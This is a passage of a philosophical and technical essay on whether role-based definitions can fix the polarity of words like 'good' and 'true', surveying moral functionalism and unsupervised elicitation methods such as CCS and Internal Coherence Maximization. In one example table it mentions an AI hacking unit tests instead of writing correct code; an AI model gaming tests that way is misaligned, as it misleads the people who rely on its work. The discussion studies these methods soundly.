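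The 2024 essay also offers new definitions, on which an act is wrong if there is a decisive moral reason not to do it, and obligatory if there is a decisive moral reason to do it. On their own, these two definitions do not determine which word is which, because swapping "wrong" with "obligatory" and "not to do it" with "to do it" gives the same pair in the opposite order. Smith distinguishes the two words elsewhere in his theory, by explaining reasons through the desires of ideal agents, who actually do what they have most reason to do.

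### Four clauses that survive the exchange

A small set of clauses shows the problem for good and bad. The right-hand column shows each clause after a polarity swap, which exchanges good with bad, better with worse, praise with blame, and favour with disfavour.

| Clause | After the swap |
|---|---|
| x is better than y exactly when y is worse than x | x is worse than y exactly when y is better than x |
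| Nothing is both good and bad | Nothing is both bad and good |
| Good acts deserve praise and bad acts deserve blame | Bad acts deserve blame and good acts deserve praise |
| People favour what they judge good and disfavour what they judge bad | People disfavour what they judge bad and favour what they judge good |

In the first row, the swap only exchanges the letters x and y, and the meaning stays the same because the row covers every pair of things. In the other rows, the swap changes only the order of the words. It therefore maps the set of clauses to itself, much as conjugation preserves the facts about adding and multiplying complex numbers.

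Suppose we apply the Ramsey definition to these clauses, with a variable for every value word, including "favour" and "disfavour". A sequence with goodness in the "good" place and badness in the "bad" place fits the clauses, provided that the other words also get their usual properties and relations. By the swap, a sequence with badness in the "good" place and goodness in the "bad" place fits too. An act is good under the definition if it has the property in the "good" place of some fitting sequence. A robbery, for example, has the property of badness, which is in the "good" place of the swapped sequence, so the robbery is good. It is also bad, because badness is in the "bad" place of the original sequence. By the same reasoning, every good act is also bad, which contradicts the second clause, that nothing is both.

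Requiring a unique sequence avoids the contradiction, but it leaves "good" undefined, because there are at least two sequences. Lewis's later view would presumably imply that the word refers to nothing, since goodness and badness are so unlike each other. On Bedard's version, "Nothing is both good and bad" is still true, because it is true on both assignments, but "Helping a stranger is good" is neither true nor false, because it is true on one and false on the other. Like the wholly invented tove passage, the four clauses support inferences but don't determine which word is positive and which is negative.

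### Adding an anchor

The swapped sequence no longer fits if we add "Inflicting pain is bad" to the four clauses and keep the ordinary meaning of "inflicting pain". The swap turns the new clause into "Inflicting pain is good", which contradicts the rest of the set because inflicting pain has the property in the "bad" place and nothing has both properties.

An output clause can also distinguish good from bad. Suppose we add "People usually do what they favour and avoid what they disfavour", and keep the meanings of "do" and "avoid" fixed. The swap turns this into "People usually do what they disfavour and avoid what they favour", which is false if the original is true. The added clause therefore determines which attitude is favouring. The fourth clause then determines which property is goodness, because people favour what they judge good, and the third determines which response is praise.

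Neither addition distinguishes "better" from "worse". In the four clauses, these two words are linked only to each other, so we can still exchange them without changing anything else. We need another clause to link them to "good" and "bad", such as "Anything good is better than anything bad". That clause remains true under the full polarity swap, because "Anything bad is worse than anything good" means the same thing, but it rules out exchanging "better" and "worse" separately. An anchor therefore helps only the words connected to it, so a moral vocabulary that falls into unconnected groups needs an anchor for each group.

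The anchoring words must also mean something to the reader. Suppose the added clause is "Inflicting flonk is bad", where "flonk" is an invented word with no opposite. Formally, this breaks the symmetry as well as "pain" does, because the set now contains a clause linking flonk to bad and none linking it to good. But a reader who doesn't know what flonk is learns only that bad goes with flonk. If the passage also says that giving "spreel" is good, even the formal asymmetry disappears, because the swap can also exchange "flonk" and "spreel".

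### Lopsided moral words

Real moral vocabulary is less symmetrical than the four clauses. Suppose someone must choose one of several trains that all leave at the same moment. With two trains, taking one is obligatory exactly when taking the other is wrong, and this remains true if "obligatory" and "wrong" are swapped. With three trains, taking one is obligatory exactly when taking each of the other two is wrong. Swapping the words would now mean that taking one train is wrong exactly when taking each of the other two is obligatory, but nobody can have a duty to take two trains that leave together. (Philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas, in which a person's duties conflict, would dispute this.) Counting options can therefore distinguish "obligatory" from "wrong" without any example of a wrong act or any link from judgement to conduct.

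The two internal role clauses that Jackson and Pettit discuss differ in the same way. Nearly everyone accepts the first, "The best option is never wrong". The swap turns it into "The worst option is never obligatory", which is also true if some option is better than another. The more demanding clause, which people dispute, implies that every option except the best is wrong. The swap turns this into the claim that every option except the worst is obligatory, which is absurd when there are three options, so only the disputed clause rules out the swap.

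Forgiveness and innocence are other candidates. People forgive wrongs, but English has no common word for releasing someone from a debt of gratitude. Someone who hasn't done a particular wrong is innocent of it, but there is no equally familiar word for someone who hasn't done a particular good deed. It would be surprising if a full moral vocabulary, with hundreds of such words, were perfectly symmetrical. English text also has measurable asymmetries, such as how often each word of a pair occurs.

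Internal asymmetries can rule out the polarity swap, but they do not show that the words concern value. Words outside ethics can follow the same pattern as "obligatory" and "wrong". If exactly one of three horses will win a race, a win for one is certain exactly when a win for each of the other two is impossible, so "certain" and "impossible" fit the three-train pattern equally well. A reader who already knows a moral language could recognise the pattern and translate invented words correctly, if something else in the passage suggested that its subject was ethics. A reader without a moral language could learn which of the two words applies to at most one option, but not that the word has anything to do with duty.

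### The functionalist's reply

A functionalist can point out that the theory has defined moral words by input and output clauses, as well as internal role clauses, from the start. Jackson and Pettit give a reason for including them. They think moral language exists because people who live together need acceptable ways to settle conflicts of interest. For that purpose, moral words must pick out properties worth promoting, which the input clauses specify. People must also be able to reason about those properties, which the internal role clauses cover, and believing that an act has one of them must tend to affect behaviour, which the output clauses cover.

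The reply succeeds against the polarity swap on weak assumptions. The output clause can have exceptions, such as a swindler who judges an act wrong and does it anyway. As long as people in general do what they judge good more often than what they judge bad, the swapped clause is false. The input clauses can also be incomplete. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, imagines two people who disagree about euthanasia because one regards human life as sacrosanct, while the other thinks that what is right maximises well-being within certain limits. They may well connect "right" with different properties, but neither thinks that suffering is good and kindness bad, so their dispute doesn't threaten the polarity of their words.

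Williamson's worry is more serious for exact definitions than for polarity. Every added clause reduces the number of sequences that fit, but it also raises the chance that none does, because people's moral beliefs contain mistakes and contradictions. Functionalists respond by looking for properties that fit folk morality nearly enough, but the swapped sequence also nearly fits. With four symmetrical clauses and one anchor, it satisfies four of the five. Robinson takes the moral properties to be the best of the near-enough candidates, which favors the unswapped sequence, but only by one clause. A long list of agreed examples makes that result much safer.

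### Whether the account is still purely relational

Jackson and Pettit's moral functionalism defines rightness only through its relations to other things. But those things include killing, suffering, belief and behaviour, and the words for them keep their ordinary meanings. So moral functionalism is not a purely relational account, if that means one that builds the meaning of "good" entirely from its links to other value words.

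Replacing "killing", "suffering" and "do" with variables as well would make the definition stricter but leave it with almost no content. Putnam's relabelling argument shows that one can match a structure to any large enough collection of objects, so a Ramsey sentence with no ordinary descriptive words would require little more than that enough things exist. The definition is informative because it keeps most of the ordinary words.

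Yablo makes a related objection to Jackson in *Red, Bitter, Best*. The property that a phrase like "the property that plays the rightness role" picks out depends on what the other words in the role's description refer to, so the phrase may not help someone who doesn't already know that. Some of those other words may be evaluative. Jackson relies on mature folk morality, the beliefs people would reach after enough debate and critical reflection. Yablo replies that debate can go wrong, for instance when people give in to self-interest, so what matters is where reasonable debate would lead. But "reasonable" is a value word. If its meaning comes from a mature theory of reasons, and the mature theory is the one we would reach by the most reasonable route, the definition is circular.

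Yablo's argument seems strong against the claim that the clauses determine exactly which acts are right. It gives much less reason to doubt that they distinguish good from bad, because "suffering" and "do" are not value words, and readers can understand them before moral debate is settled.

The way people learn the clauses matters too. Jackson and Pettit say that parents point out examples of good and bad acts, show children what behaviour a moral judgement calls for, and teach them how to reason with the words. Children who learn this way come to classify acts and respond to them, not just remember sentences about them. A prompt can contain only the sentences, so its input clauses tie "blick" to stored meanings and not to acts. An output clause such as "People do what they judge tove" lets a model predict people's behaviour, but the clause is supposed to hold of anyone who makes the judgement,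 including the model.

Finally, the two kinds of anchor can disagree. A passage might state that inflicting pain is tove and that people praise, seek out and do whatever they judge tove. The first statement suggests that "tove" means bad, and the second that it means good. Most English speakers would probably decide that it means good and that these people are cruel, giving the output clause priority over the input clause. Jackson and Pettit's definition includes both kinds of clause but no rule for weighing them. Moral Twin Earth, a well-known thought experiment in philosophy, centers on a similar choice.

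## Can consistency alone show which side is true or good?

Moral functionalists rely on clauses about suffering and conduct to tell good from bad. Computer scientists have tried to use less information, by writing programs that sort adjectives, factual statements or moral claims into two groups, mostly by checking which items go together. The sorting does not show which group is the positive or true one, so each method needs some further fact to label the groups.

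### Adjectives joined by "and" and "but"

Writers usually join two adjectives with "and" when both are favourable or both unfavourable, as in "fair and legitimate" or "corrupt and brutal". "Fair and brutal" sounds odd, while "fair but brutal" does not. In *Predicting the Semantic Orientation of Adjectives*, Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown (1997) used this pattern to sort adjectives from 21 million words of the Wall Street Journal without a dictionary. To check the results, they labelled 1,336 common adjectives by hand, 657 as positive and 679 as negative.

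Their program first predicted whether each pair of adjectives joined in the newspaper had the same polarity. It was right 82% of the time, only a little better than the 78% from always predicting "same". The program then used all the predictions together to divide the adjectives into two groups. This grouping was 78% accurate on a set of 730 adjectives and 92% accurate on the 236 with the most links to others.

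The links show only whether two words belong on the same side. They would fit equally well if the group containing "fair" were called negative and the group containing "brutal" positive. Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown therefore counted how often the words occurred and labeled the group with the higher average frequency positive. They based this on the distinction linguists make between marked and unmarked words. In a pair of opposites, the unmarked word is the one that works in a neutral question. "How good was the film?" leaves open whether it was any good, but "How bad was the film?" suggests that it was bad, so "good" is the unmarked word. The unmarked word is usually the positive one, and the two researchers had found in earlier work that it was also the more frequent one about 81% of the time.

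Word frequency is weak evidence of which word in a single pair is positive, but it becomes strong evidence when many pairs are combined. If the more common word is the positive one in 80% of pairs, and the pairs are independent, the more common word will be the negative one in a majority of eleven pairs only about 1% of the time.

In English text, one group of words is more common than the other, so the two groups are not interchangeable. But the rule that the more common group is positive came from researchers who already knew English. Without that rule, a program could determine only which group was more common. The method also needs a lot of text, and in the wholly invented tove passage, "tove" and "blick" occur only three times each.

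### A search for truth inside the model

Language models sometimes repeat common misconceptions, so a model's output can be false even when its internal calculations contain the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find those answers without giving their program any correct ones to learn from. Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, has four steps:

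1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the ending itself no longer separates them.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers interpret this number as the probability that the version is true.

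Training adjusts the probe to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. If the probe gives p₊ to the "Yes" version of a question and p₋ to the "No" version, the loss for that question is

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement, which would add 0.25 to the loss for each question.

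Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1. The loss is (0.9 − 0.9)² + 0.1² = 0.01. If we swap the numbers, so that "Yes" gets 0.1 and "No" gets 0.9, the loss is (0.1 − 0.1)² + 0.1² = 0.01 again. Swapping any two numbers leaves the loss unchanged, because the first term equals (p₊ + p₋ − 1)², the second is the square of the smaller number, and neither depends on their order. Training can therefore produce a probe that gives high numbers to truths or one that gives high numbers to falsehoods.

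Burns and colleagues knew that consistency alone doesn't show which side is true, so they calculated the accuracy of contrast-consistent search (CCS) with the sides labelled each way and reported the higher figure. CCS averaged 71.2% over five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. A probe that was right 28.8% of the time would also have counted as 71.2% accurate. CCS found the two sides without using correct answers, but the evaluation used them to decide which side to call true.

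### Breaking the tie with "and"

Burns and colleagues also suggest how one could tell which side is true without being given any answers. The probe might put "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" on opposite sides. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false sentence, and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The false side is the one where the probe puts the "and" sentence.

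CCS relies only on negation. "Not" turns true into false and false into true, and swapping "true" with "false" doesn't change that rule, so negation alone can't show which side is true. The same swap turns AND into OR, as it did for the logic gate, so a sentence that contains "and" can show which side is true. If the words for AND and OR were invented too, the two sides would again be indistinguishable, but in English the stored meaning of "and" prevents that.

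It is harder to see how the test would work for good and bad. A conjunction is true exactly when both of its statements are true, but no similar rule gives the value of doing two acts from the value of each. For example, stealing a loaf and giving it to a hungry child combines a bad act with a good one, and people disagree about whether the combination is good or bad.

Even for factual statements, passing the test does not show that a probe has found the truth. Suppose Alice wrongly believes that whales are fish and denies that they are mammals. If she reasons properly, she will reject the sentence that joins the two claims with "and" and accept the one that joins them with "or". A probe that had found Alice's opinions instead of the facts would therefore pass.

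### Other features with the same structure

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss with any set of answers, not just two opposite sets. For each question, the probe gives 1 to the version with the chosen answer and 0 to the other. The two numbers add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is zero, however arbitrary the answers are. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 sets of answers, all of which can have zero loss. The proof shows that a low loss is no evidence that the probe has found the truth, but it does not show that training will find an arbitrary set.

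Their experiments show that training can go wrong in practice. They took film reviews that CCS could normally sort into positive and negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another test, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review, attributed to Alice, and the probes learned to predict that opinion. In each case, the probe had found the most prominent feature in the activations.

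Attempts to repair CCS have run into the same difficulty. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the subtraction in step 3 removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, their endings, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth. According to *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), training on some datasets does not reliably produce a probe that performs well.

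A version of the method that compares harmful and safe statements has the same symmetry. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) pair statements like "Women are effective leaders in many fields" with ones like "Women are too emotional to lead". Their contradiction index is high when a probe accepts both statements or rejects both. In one of their examples, the safe statement scores 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one scores 0.14 and 0.86. The index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.2. Swapping the two statements' scores, so that the probe accepts the harmful one, gives the same index. Sadiekh and colleagues call that pattern "harm-aligned", because it is consistent but points in the undesired direction. A researcher has to know which statements are harmful to recognise it.

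### Internal Coherence Maximization

CCS checks each statement only against its own negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method that checks every label against all the others. Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, starts with a pile of unlabelled claims and a pretrained model, one that has learned only to predict text. It searches for the set of labels, D, with the highest score:

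U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D), the mutual predictability, is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each claim's label when shown all the other labelled claims. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The number α sets the balance between the two.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight randomly labelled claims and adds the rest one at a time. Each new claim gets the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the claims already labelled. The program then repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score has risen. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

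Wen and colleagues tested ICM on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and pairs of chatbot responses in which one is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). They trained Llama models on ICM's labels and compared their accuracy with that of CCS and of models trained on external labels.

| Dataset | CCS | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on outside labels |
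|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human annotators) |

The CCS figures are again for the better of the two directions. ICM's result was not picked this way, so ICM must have found the right side some other way.

### Would the opposite labels score as well?

An example from Wen and colleagues makes it possible to compare a labelling with its opposite:

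| Claim | Labels found | Opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | True |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | False |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | True | False |

Hacking a unit test means getting a program to pass an automatic check without doing its job. Neither column contains a contradiction, so I(D) is zero for both. With more than two options, the contradiction rule can distinguish a labelling from its opposite. For GSM8K, the rule is that two different answers to a problem can't both be true. If a problem has three different proposed answers and one is right, the opposite labelling marks two as true and breaks the rule. Similarly, nobody can have a duty to take two trains that leave at the same time. But the researchers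 wrote the word "True" into the GSM8K rule themselves.

For pairs, the choice depends on P(D). Both columns follow a clear pattern, but Wen and colleagues explain that the model assigns a higher probability to the two sensible claims both being "True" than to both being "False". Each claim in the prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", followed by the label. In the training text, people have mostly written "true" after claims they accept, so the stored meaning of the label word decides between the columns. If the labels were "tove" and "blick", the model would give neither column a much higher probability, and the random labels at the start would probably decide which one the search reached.

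The stored meaning appears to have a strong effect. In one test on TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong. Accuracy fell only moderately, because the search gradually corrected the early mistakes. A method guided only by agreement among labels might have spread the error to the whole set.

A model that learned better from its prompt might weaken this tie-breaker. Suppose the prompt contains 159 claims with their labels reversed, and the model has to predict the label of the 160th. A perfect learner would infer that "True" marks false claims in this prompt, and would predict the last label as confidently as it would with the ordinary labels. Since ICM predicts each label from all the others, the two labellings would then score almost the same. So ICM depends on the ordinary meaning of "True" still influencing the model's predictions despite many contrary examples.

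In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyse a closely related score in which the model predicts each label from those before it. Even a perfect learner would give the first few reversed labels a low probability, which would lower the opposite labelling's score however many labels followed. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee on accuracy that is tightest when the model's initial probabilities are closest to those of the process that produced the correct answers. They conclude that the supervision in methods that use no labels "is already embedded in the pretrained prior", the probabilities that the model brings from its training.

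Coherence is of little use without that prior knowledge. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Labelling by that rule would have been consistent, but the instructions asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on harder material, including CCS and a method related to ICM that needs less compute. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. None of the methods worked reliably on a mixture of mathematics and political value claims, where ideally the value claims would have received middling scores.

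### Moral judgements

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used ICM with four pretrained models to label claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". On 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of ordinary people's moral judgements, each model's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time. The opposite labels would have agreed at most 19% of the time, so the search found the side closer to human judgement for all four models.

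On ETHICS, a set of moral scenarios, ICM's gains varied with the type of judgement. It raised the accuracy of the model Mistral 7B from 67% to 96% on everyday judgements of wrongdoing, but only from 49% to 60% on judgements about which of two experiences was more pleasant. Some of the everyday cases came from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, so the models may have been trained on those discussions or similar ones.

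These claims contain two sets of familiar words that fix polarity: the labels "True" and "False", and value words such as "polite" and "wrong". The claim "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" should be labelled "False". Swapping only the labels incorrectly makes it "True". Swapping "polite" for "rude" as well gives "It's rude to quit a job with no notice", labelled "True", which is correct again. ICM can find the usual side only because the model has already learned both sets of words. The results are good evidence that pretrained models associate value words with the acts people apply them to, but they do not show that the relations among moral claims alone fix their polarity.

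Alizadeh and colleagues also tested 8,094 statements that attribute human rights to different social groups. The pretrained models got about 12% wrong, and ICM reduced this to 4.1%. Mutual predictability probably helps here because a label for one group makes the same label more likely for the next. The same pressure towards uniform answers could also support denying a right to everyone, if the model's training had favoured that answer.

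Political opinions show more directly that several labellings can be coherent. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to infer how particular groups, including Democrats and Republicans, would answer survey questions. The inferred answers were then given to a model as examples in a prompt, and the model predicted the group's other answers. On one American survey, its predictions were right 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% when the examples were the group's real majority answers. Examples that were equally accurate but less coherent lowered the score by about eight points, so coherence contributes something beyond the accuracy of single labels. But Democrats and Republicans give opposite answers to many political questions, and coherence doesn't single out either party's answers. Which set the search finds depends on the group's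 name and what the model has learned about that group. The method brought no significant gain for political independents, whose views are harder to infer from the name.

### Answers that survive translation

The blog post *Alignment from equivariance II* proposes using consistency between languages to find out what an AI means, as distinct from the words it uses. A tester asks a model a question of the form "Should I do X?" in English, has the same model translate the question into German, and then asks it the German version. The model passes if it answers "yes" and "ja", or "no" and "nein". For longer answers, the model also judges whether its English and German replies are reasonable translations of each other. The post reports no experiments, and its author does not know how often models would pass.

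The test would catch a model whose verdicts depend on the wording or language of a question. A uniform swap is different. Suppose one asks whether it is good to return a lost purse:

| Model | English answer | German answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | ja | passes |
| Good and bad exchanged in both languages | no | nein | passes |
| Exchanged in English only, question translated by someone else | no | ja | fails |
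| Exchanged in English only, question translated by the model | no | nein | passes |

In the last row, the model uses the English word "good" to mean bad, so it translates "good" as "schlecht", the German for "bad". It then answers in ordinary German that returning a purse is not bad. An outside translator would expose that mismatch, because the dictionary fixes the link between the languages. But an outside translator would not expose the swap in the second row, and adding French or Japanese would not help if the swap extended to them too.

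The post presents its method as a way to detect the rules that an AI follows, not as a test of moral truth. But suppose a model answers "no" when asked in English whether returning a lost purse is good, and "nein" when asked in German. It might understand the words as everyone else does and disapprove of returning purses, or it might approve of returning them and use "good" and "gut" to mean bad. Translation can't distinguish these cases, since the answers are the same in both. A better test would give the model control of a lost purse and see whether it returns the purse.

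## Can a network learn what a symbol means from the prompt alone?

Internal Coherence Maximization can tell true from false only because the pretrained model has already learned how people use the word "True". To see what roles can do without this prior learning, researchers have trained small networks from scratch on symbols whose meanings change from one text to the next. The weights of these networks hold no fixed meaning for any symbol, so how a network uses a symbol depends on the symbols around it.

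### Text in a new code every time

An ordinary language model gives a token the same embedding wherever it occurs. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, instead gave each token a random vector that stayed the same throughout one training text but changed in the next. A network trained this way treats "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" as the same phrase, because consistently replacing each letter with another turns one into the other.

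The network still predicted text fairly well after reading enough of it. After 511 characters its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely characters it was choosing among, was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary network. In effect, it treats every text as a cipher. In one test, "z" stood for an unknown letter in a story about a man called Joe who lost his "zat". At first b, h, c and m were all plausible, but by the end, after words like "zackward", only b was. Across 1,000 coded texts, Huang and colleagues recovered the code with an average precision of 99.6%.

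Reading these guesses required training a second, smaller network with fixed embeddings for the ordinary letters. The first network treats coded and plain text alike, so its output cannot show which symbol stands for b.

The deciphering works because English letters behave so differently from one another. Exchanging any two letters would turn most text into nonsense, so the structure of English spelling is close to rigid. In some algebraic structures, however, some symbols are interchangeable.

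### Algebra with shuffled letters

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation is associative, meaning (xy)z = x(yz). The set has an identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, in which 9 and 5 make 2, and 12 is the identity. Cyclic groups work like clocks with any number of hours. Dihedral groups consist of the rotations and reflections that leave a regular polygon looking the same, and the order of combination can matter in these groups.

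Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Algebra*) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, on facts about such groups. Its vocabulary had sixteen symbols, an equals sign and a comma. A fact like "kb=i" means that k combined with b gives i. For each training sequence, a program picked one or more groups of three to ten elements and randomly assigned letters to the elements, so k could be the identity in one sequence and a reflection of a square in the next. Each sequence contained 200 facts, and the four-layer network learned to predict the next token.

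In a sequence that long, a network can answer about 90% of queries by finding the same product, or its reversal, earlier in the sequence. Todd and colleagues therefore tested the network on queries where neither appeared elsewhere, and it still answered 99.4% correctly. The network needed more facts for larger groups. For the dihedral group with ten elements, accuracy became nearly perfect only at around 200 facts, while 75 to 100 were enough for the smaller dihedral groups.

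### Two elements with the same role

The smallest group in the training data has three elements. One can picture them as three things to do to an equilateral triangle: leave it alone, turn it a third of the way round clockwise, or turn it a third anticlockwise. Suppose that in one sequence p stands for leaving it alone, k for the clockwise turn and m for the anticlockwise one. Each cell of the table shows the result of combining its row's element with its column's element.

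| | p | k | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p** | p | k | m |
| **k** | k | m | p |
| **m** | m | p | k |

Two clockwise turns have the same result as one anticlockwise turn, so kk = m.

We can pick out only p by its role, since it is the only letter that gives itself when combined with itself. If we exchange k and m throughout the table, kk = m becomes mm = k, km = p becomes mk = p, pk = k becomes pm = m, and kp = k becomes mp = m. All of these are already in the table, and pp = p doesn't change. The exchange is therefore an automorphism, and any description of k in terms of products also fits m. The three complex cube roots of 1 form this same group under multiplication, and complex conjugation, which exchanges i and −i, leaves 1 in place and exchanges the other two roots.

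Suppose the network has seen pk = k and kk = m and has to complete "mk=". No element appears twice in a column of a group's multiplication table. Both facts belong to the k column, so they rule out k and m, and the answer is p. If the program had swapped k and m, so that k stood for the anticlockwise turn, all nine products would have been the same. The network can therefore answer every query about this group even though the sequence doesn't show which letter stands for the clockwise turn.

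The network must keep k and m apart, because kk = m while mk = p, but this requires only two different tokens, not two different roles. The letters work much like "i" in Shapiro's account, as parameters that each stand for one of two things nobody has told apart.

Huang and colleagues proved that, on a long enough text in any language, an ideal model that starts with no idea which symbol is which will on average predict almost as well as one that knows the code. Roughly, each new token either helps to narrow down the code or is about equally likely under every code that is still possible. Uncertainty that never goes away, like that about k and m, therefore makes no difference to the predictions.

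### Unfamiliar groups, and tables without laws

There are five groups with eight elements, and the training data included two of them. The network did about as well on the other three as on those two. One of the three can be pictured as a row of three light switches. Each element is a choice of which switches to flip, and combining two elements means making both sets of flips. The identity flips nothing, and it is the only element with a distinct role in the table of products. The other seven all have the same role, since an automorphism can carry any of them to any other, so the table does not distinguish flipping one switch from flipping all three.

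This is good evidence that a role can be enough for inference. The letters had no meaning outside the sequence, the groups were new to the network, and most letters in the switches group shared a role with other letters.

The sequence did not supply everything, though. To get from pk = k and kk = m to mk = p, the network also has to treat the letters as elements of a group, which it learned to do from its training data. Todd and colleagues tested what happens when the laws no longer hold:

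- A magma is a table of products that obeys no laws at all. On products that the sequence did not state, accuracy was close to zero.
- A quasigroup is a table in which no element repeats in a row or column, as in a sudoku, but which need not be associative. Accuracy never rose above 50%. When eliminating the letters already used in the same row and column left a single answer, it reached 100% with about 50 facts.
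- A semigroup is associative but may lack an identity and inverses. The network solved these almost perfectly when it had enough facts.

A perfect reasoner could only guess at the missing entries of a magma. The network may have done worse than guessing because it applied a rule that holds for groups but not for magmas in general, that no letter repeats within a row or column. In an eight-letter table filled in at random, the right answer already appears elsewhere in the same row or column about 85% of the time, so a network that eliminates such letters will usually eliminate the right one. A symbol's role in a prompt is therefore informative only to a reader who knows, or correctly assumes, what kind of structure the prompt describes.

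### How the network finds an answer

Todd and colleagues proposed five strategies that the network might use. For each strategy, they built test sequences that contained the facts it needs and removed any facts that would have allowed an easier form of copying. The accuracies are for sequences of 50 facts.

| Strategy | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | kb = i gives kb = i | 100% |
| Commutative copying | bk = i gives kb = i | 98% |
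| Identity recognition | pb = b shows that p is the identity, so pk = k | 99% |
| Cancellation | pk = k and kk = m leave only p for mk | 97% |
| Associativity | xg = f, gd = y and fd = z give xy = z | 60% |

Todd and colleagues also intervened in the network's calculations, because a network could score highly without using the strategy. They tested its attention heads, the components of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. For each head, they recorded its output on a sequence where copying would work, then inserted that output while the network processed a sequence where copying was impossible. Inserting the output of one head in the last layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head also had the largest effect for commutative copying, 0.48.

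The head copies indiscriminately. When a sequence contained both a true fact, kc = f, and a false one, kc = j, the head promoted both f and j. In dihedral groups, where kb and bk can differ, it promoted the right answer in only 32.5% of the commutative copying sequences, because it still copied from the reversed fact.

Identity recognition has two parts. One head promotes both letters in the query, and the copying head, in addition to copying, suppresses whichever letter earlier facts show to be the identity. Todd and colleagues deliberately triggered this process in queries that did not involve the identity. They inserted a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity and shifted the activations in the direction that separates identity queries from others. The network then answered with the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time. This is strong evidence that the network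 gets a letter's role from the sequence, since changing the apparent role changed how the network treated the letter.

Cancellation also combines two parts, one that promotes every letter known to belong to the same group and one that suppresses letters already ruled out. The network learned these skills in a fairly regular order. It first learned where the equals signs and commas go, then which letters belong together, then how to copy. Identity recognition and cancellation then improved together, and associativity came last.

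Associativity also remained the weakest skill. Accuracy on it fell to 40% with 200 facts and varied widely between networks of different sizes. This makes the success with semigroups surprising, since associativity is the only law they have to satisfy, though some semigroups have very repetitive tables, which may have made other shortcuts possible. The other four strategies use facts that share a letter with the query, while associativity requires an intermediate result (f in the example) that isn't in the query. Reasoning with value words often has this form. To conclude from the tove passage that people dran much of what fendles do, a reader has to use "tove" as an intermediate step. A four-layer network that answers immediately is a poor guide to how well large models do this, especially when they can write out intermediate steps. But it does show that a network can use roles reliably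 for one-step inferences and unreliably for longer ones.

### What makes a network rely on roles

Todd and colleagues forced their network to use roles by reshuffling the letters every time. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked how much of this pressure a network needs. They trained networks on short sequences that follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. With words in place of their arbitrary tokens, a prompt might be "fig oak oak elm ash". The first three words follow ABB, so the right continuation is "ash". After "fig oak fig elm ash", it would be "elm".

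To test whether the network represented the roles separately from the tokens, they averaged its activations at the third token over many ABA prompts, and separately over many ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they then subtracted the ABA average from the activations at the third token and added the ABB average. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer that would be right under the other pattern. They measured it when the network first became accurate.

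| What varied | Least varied training data | More varied training data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: about 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
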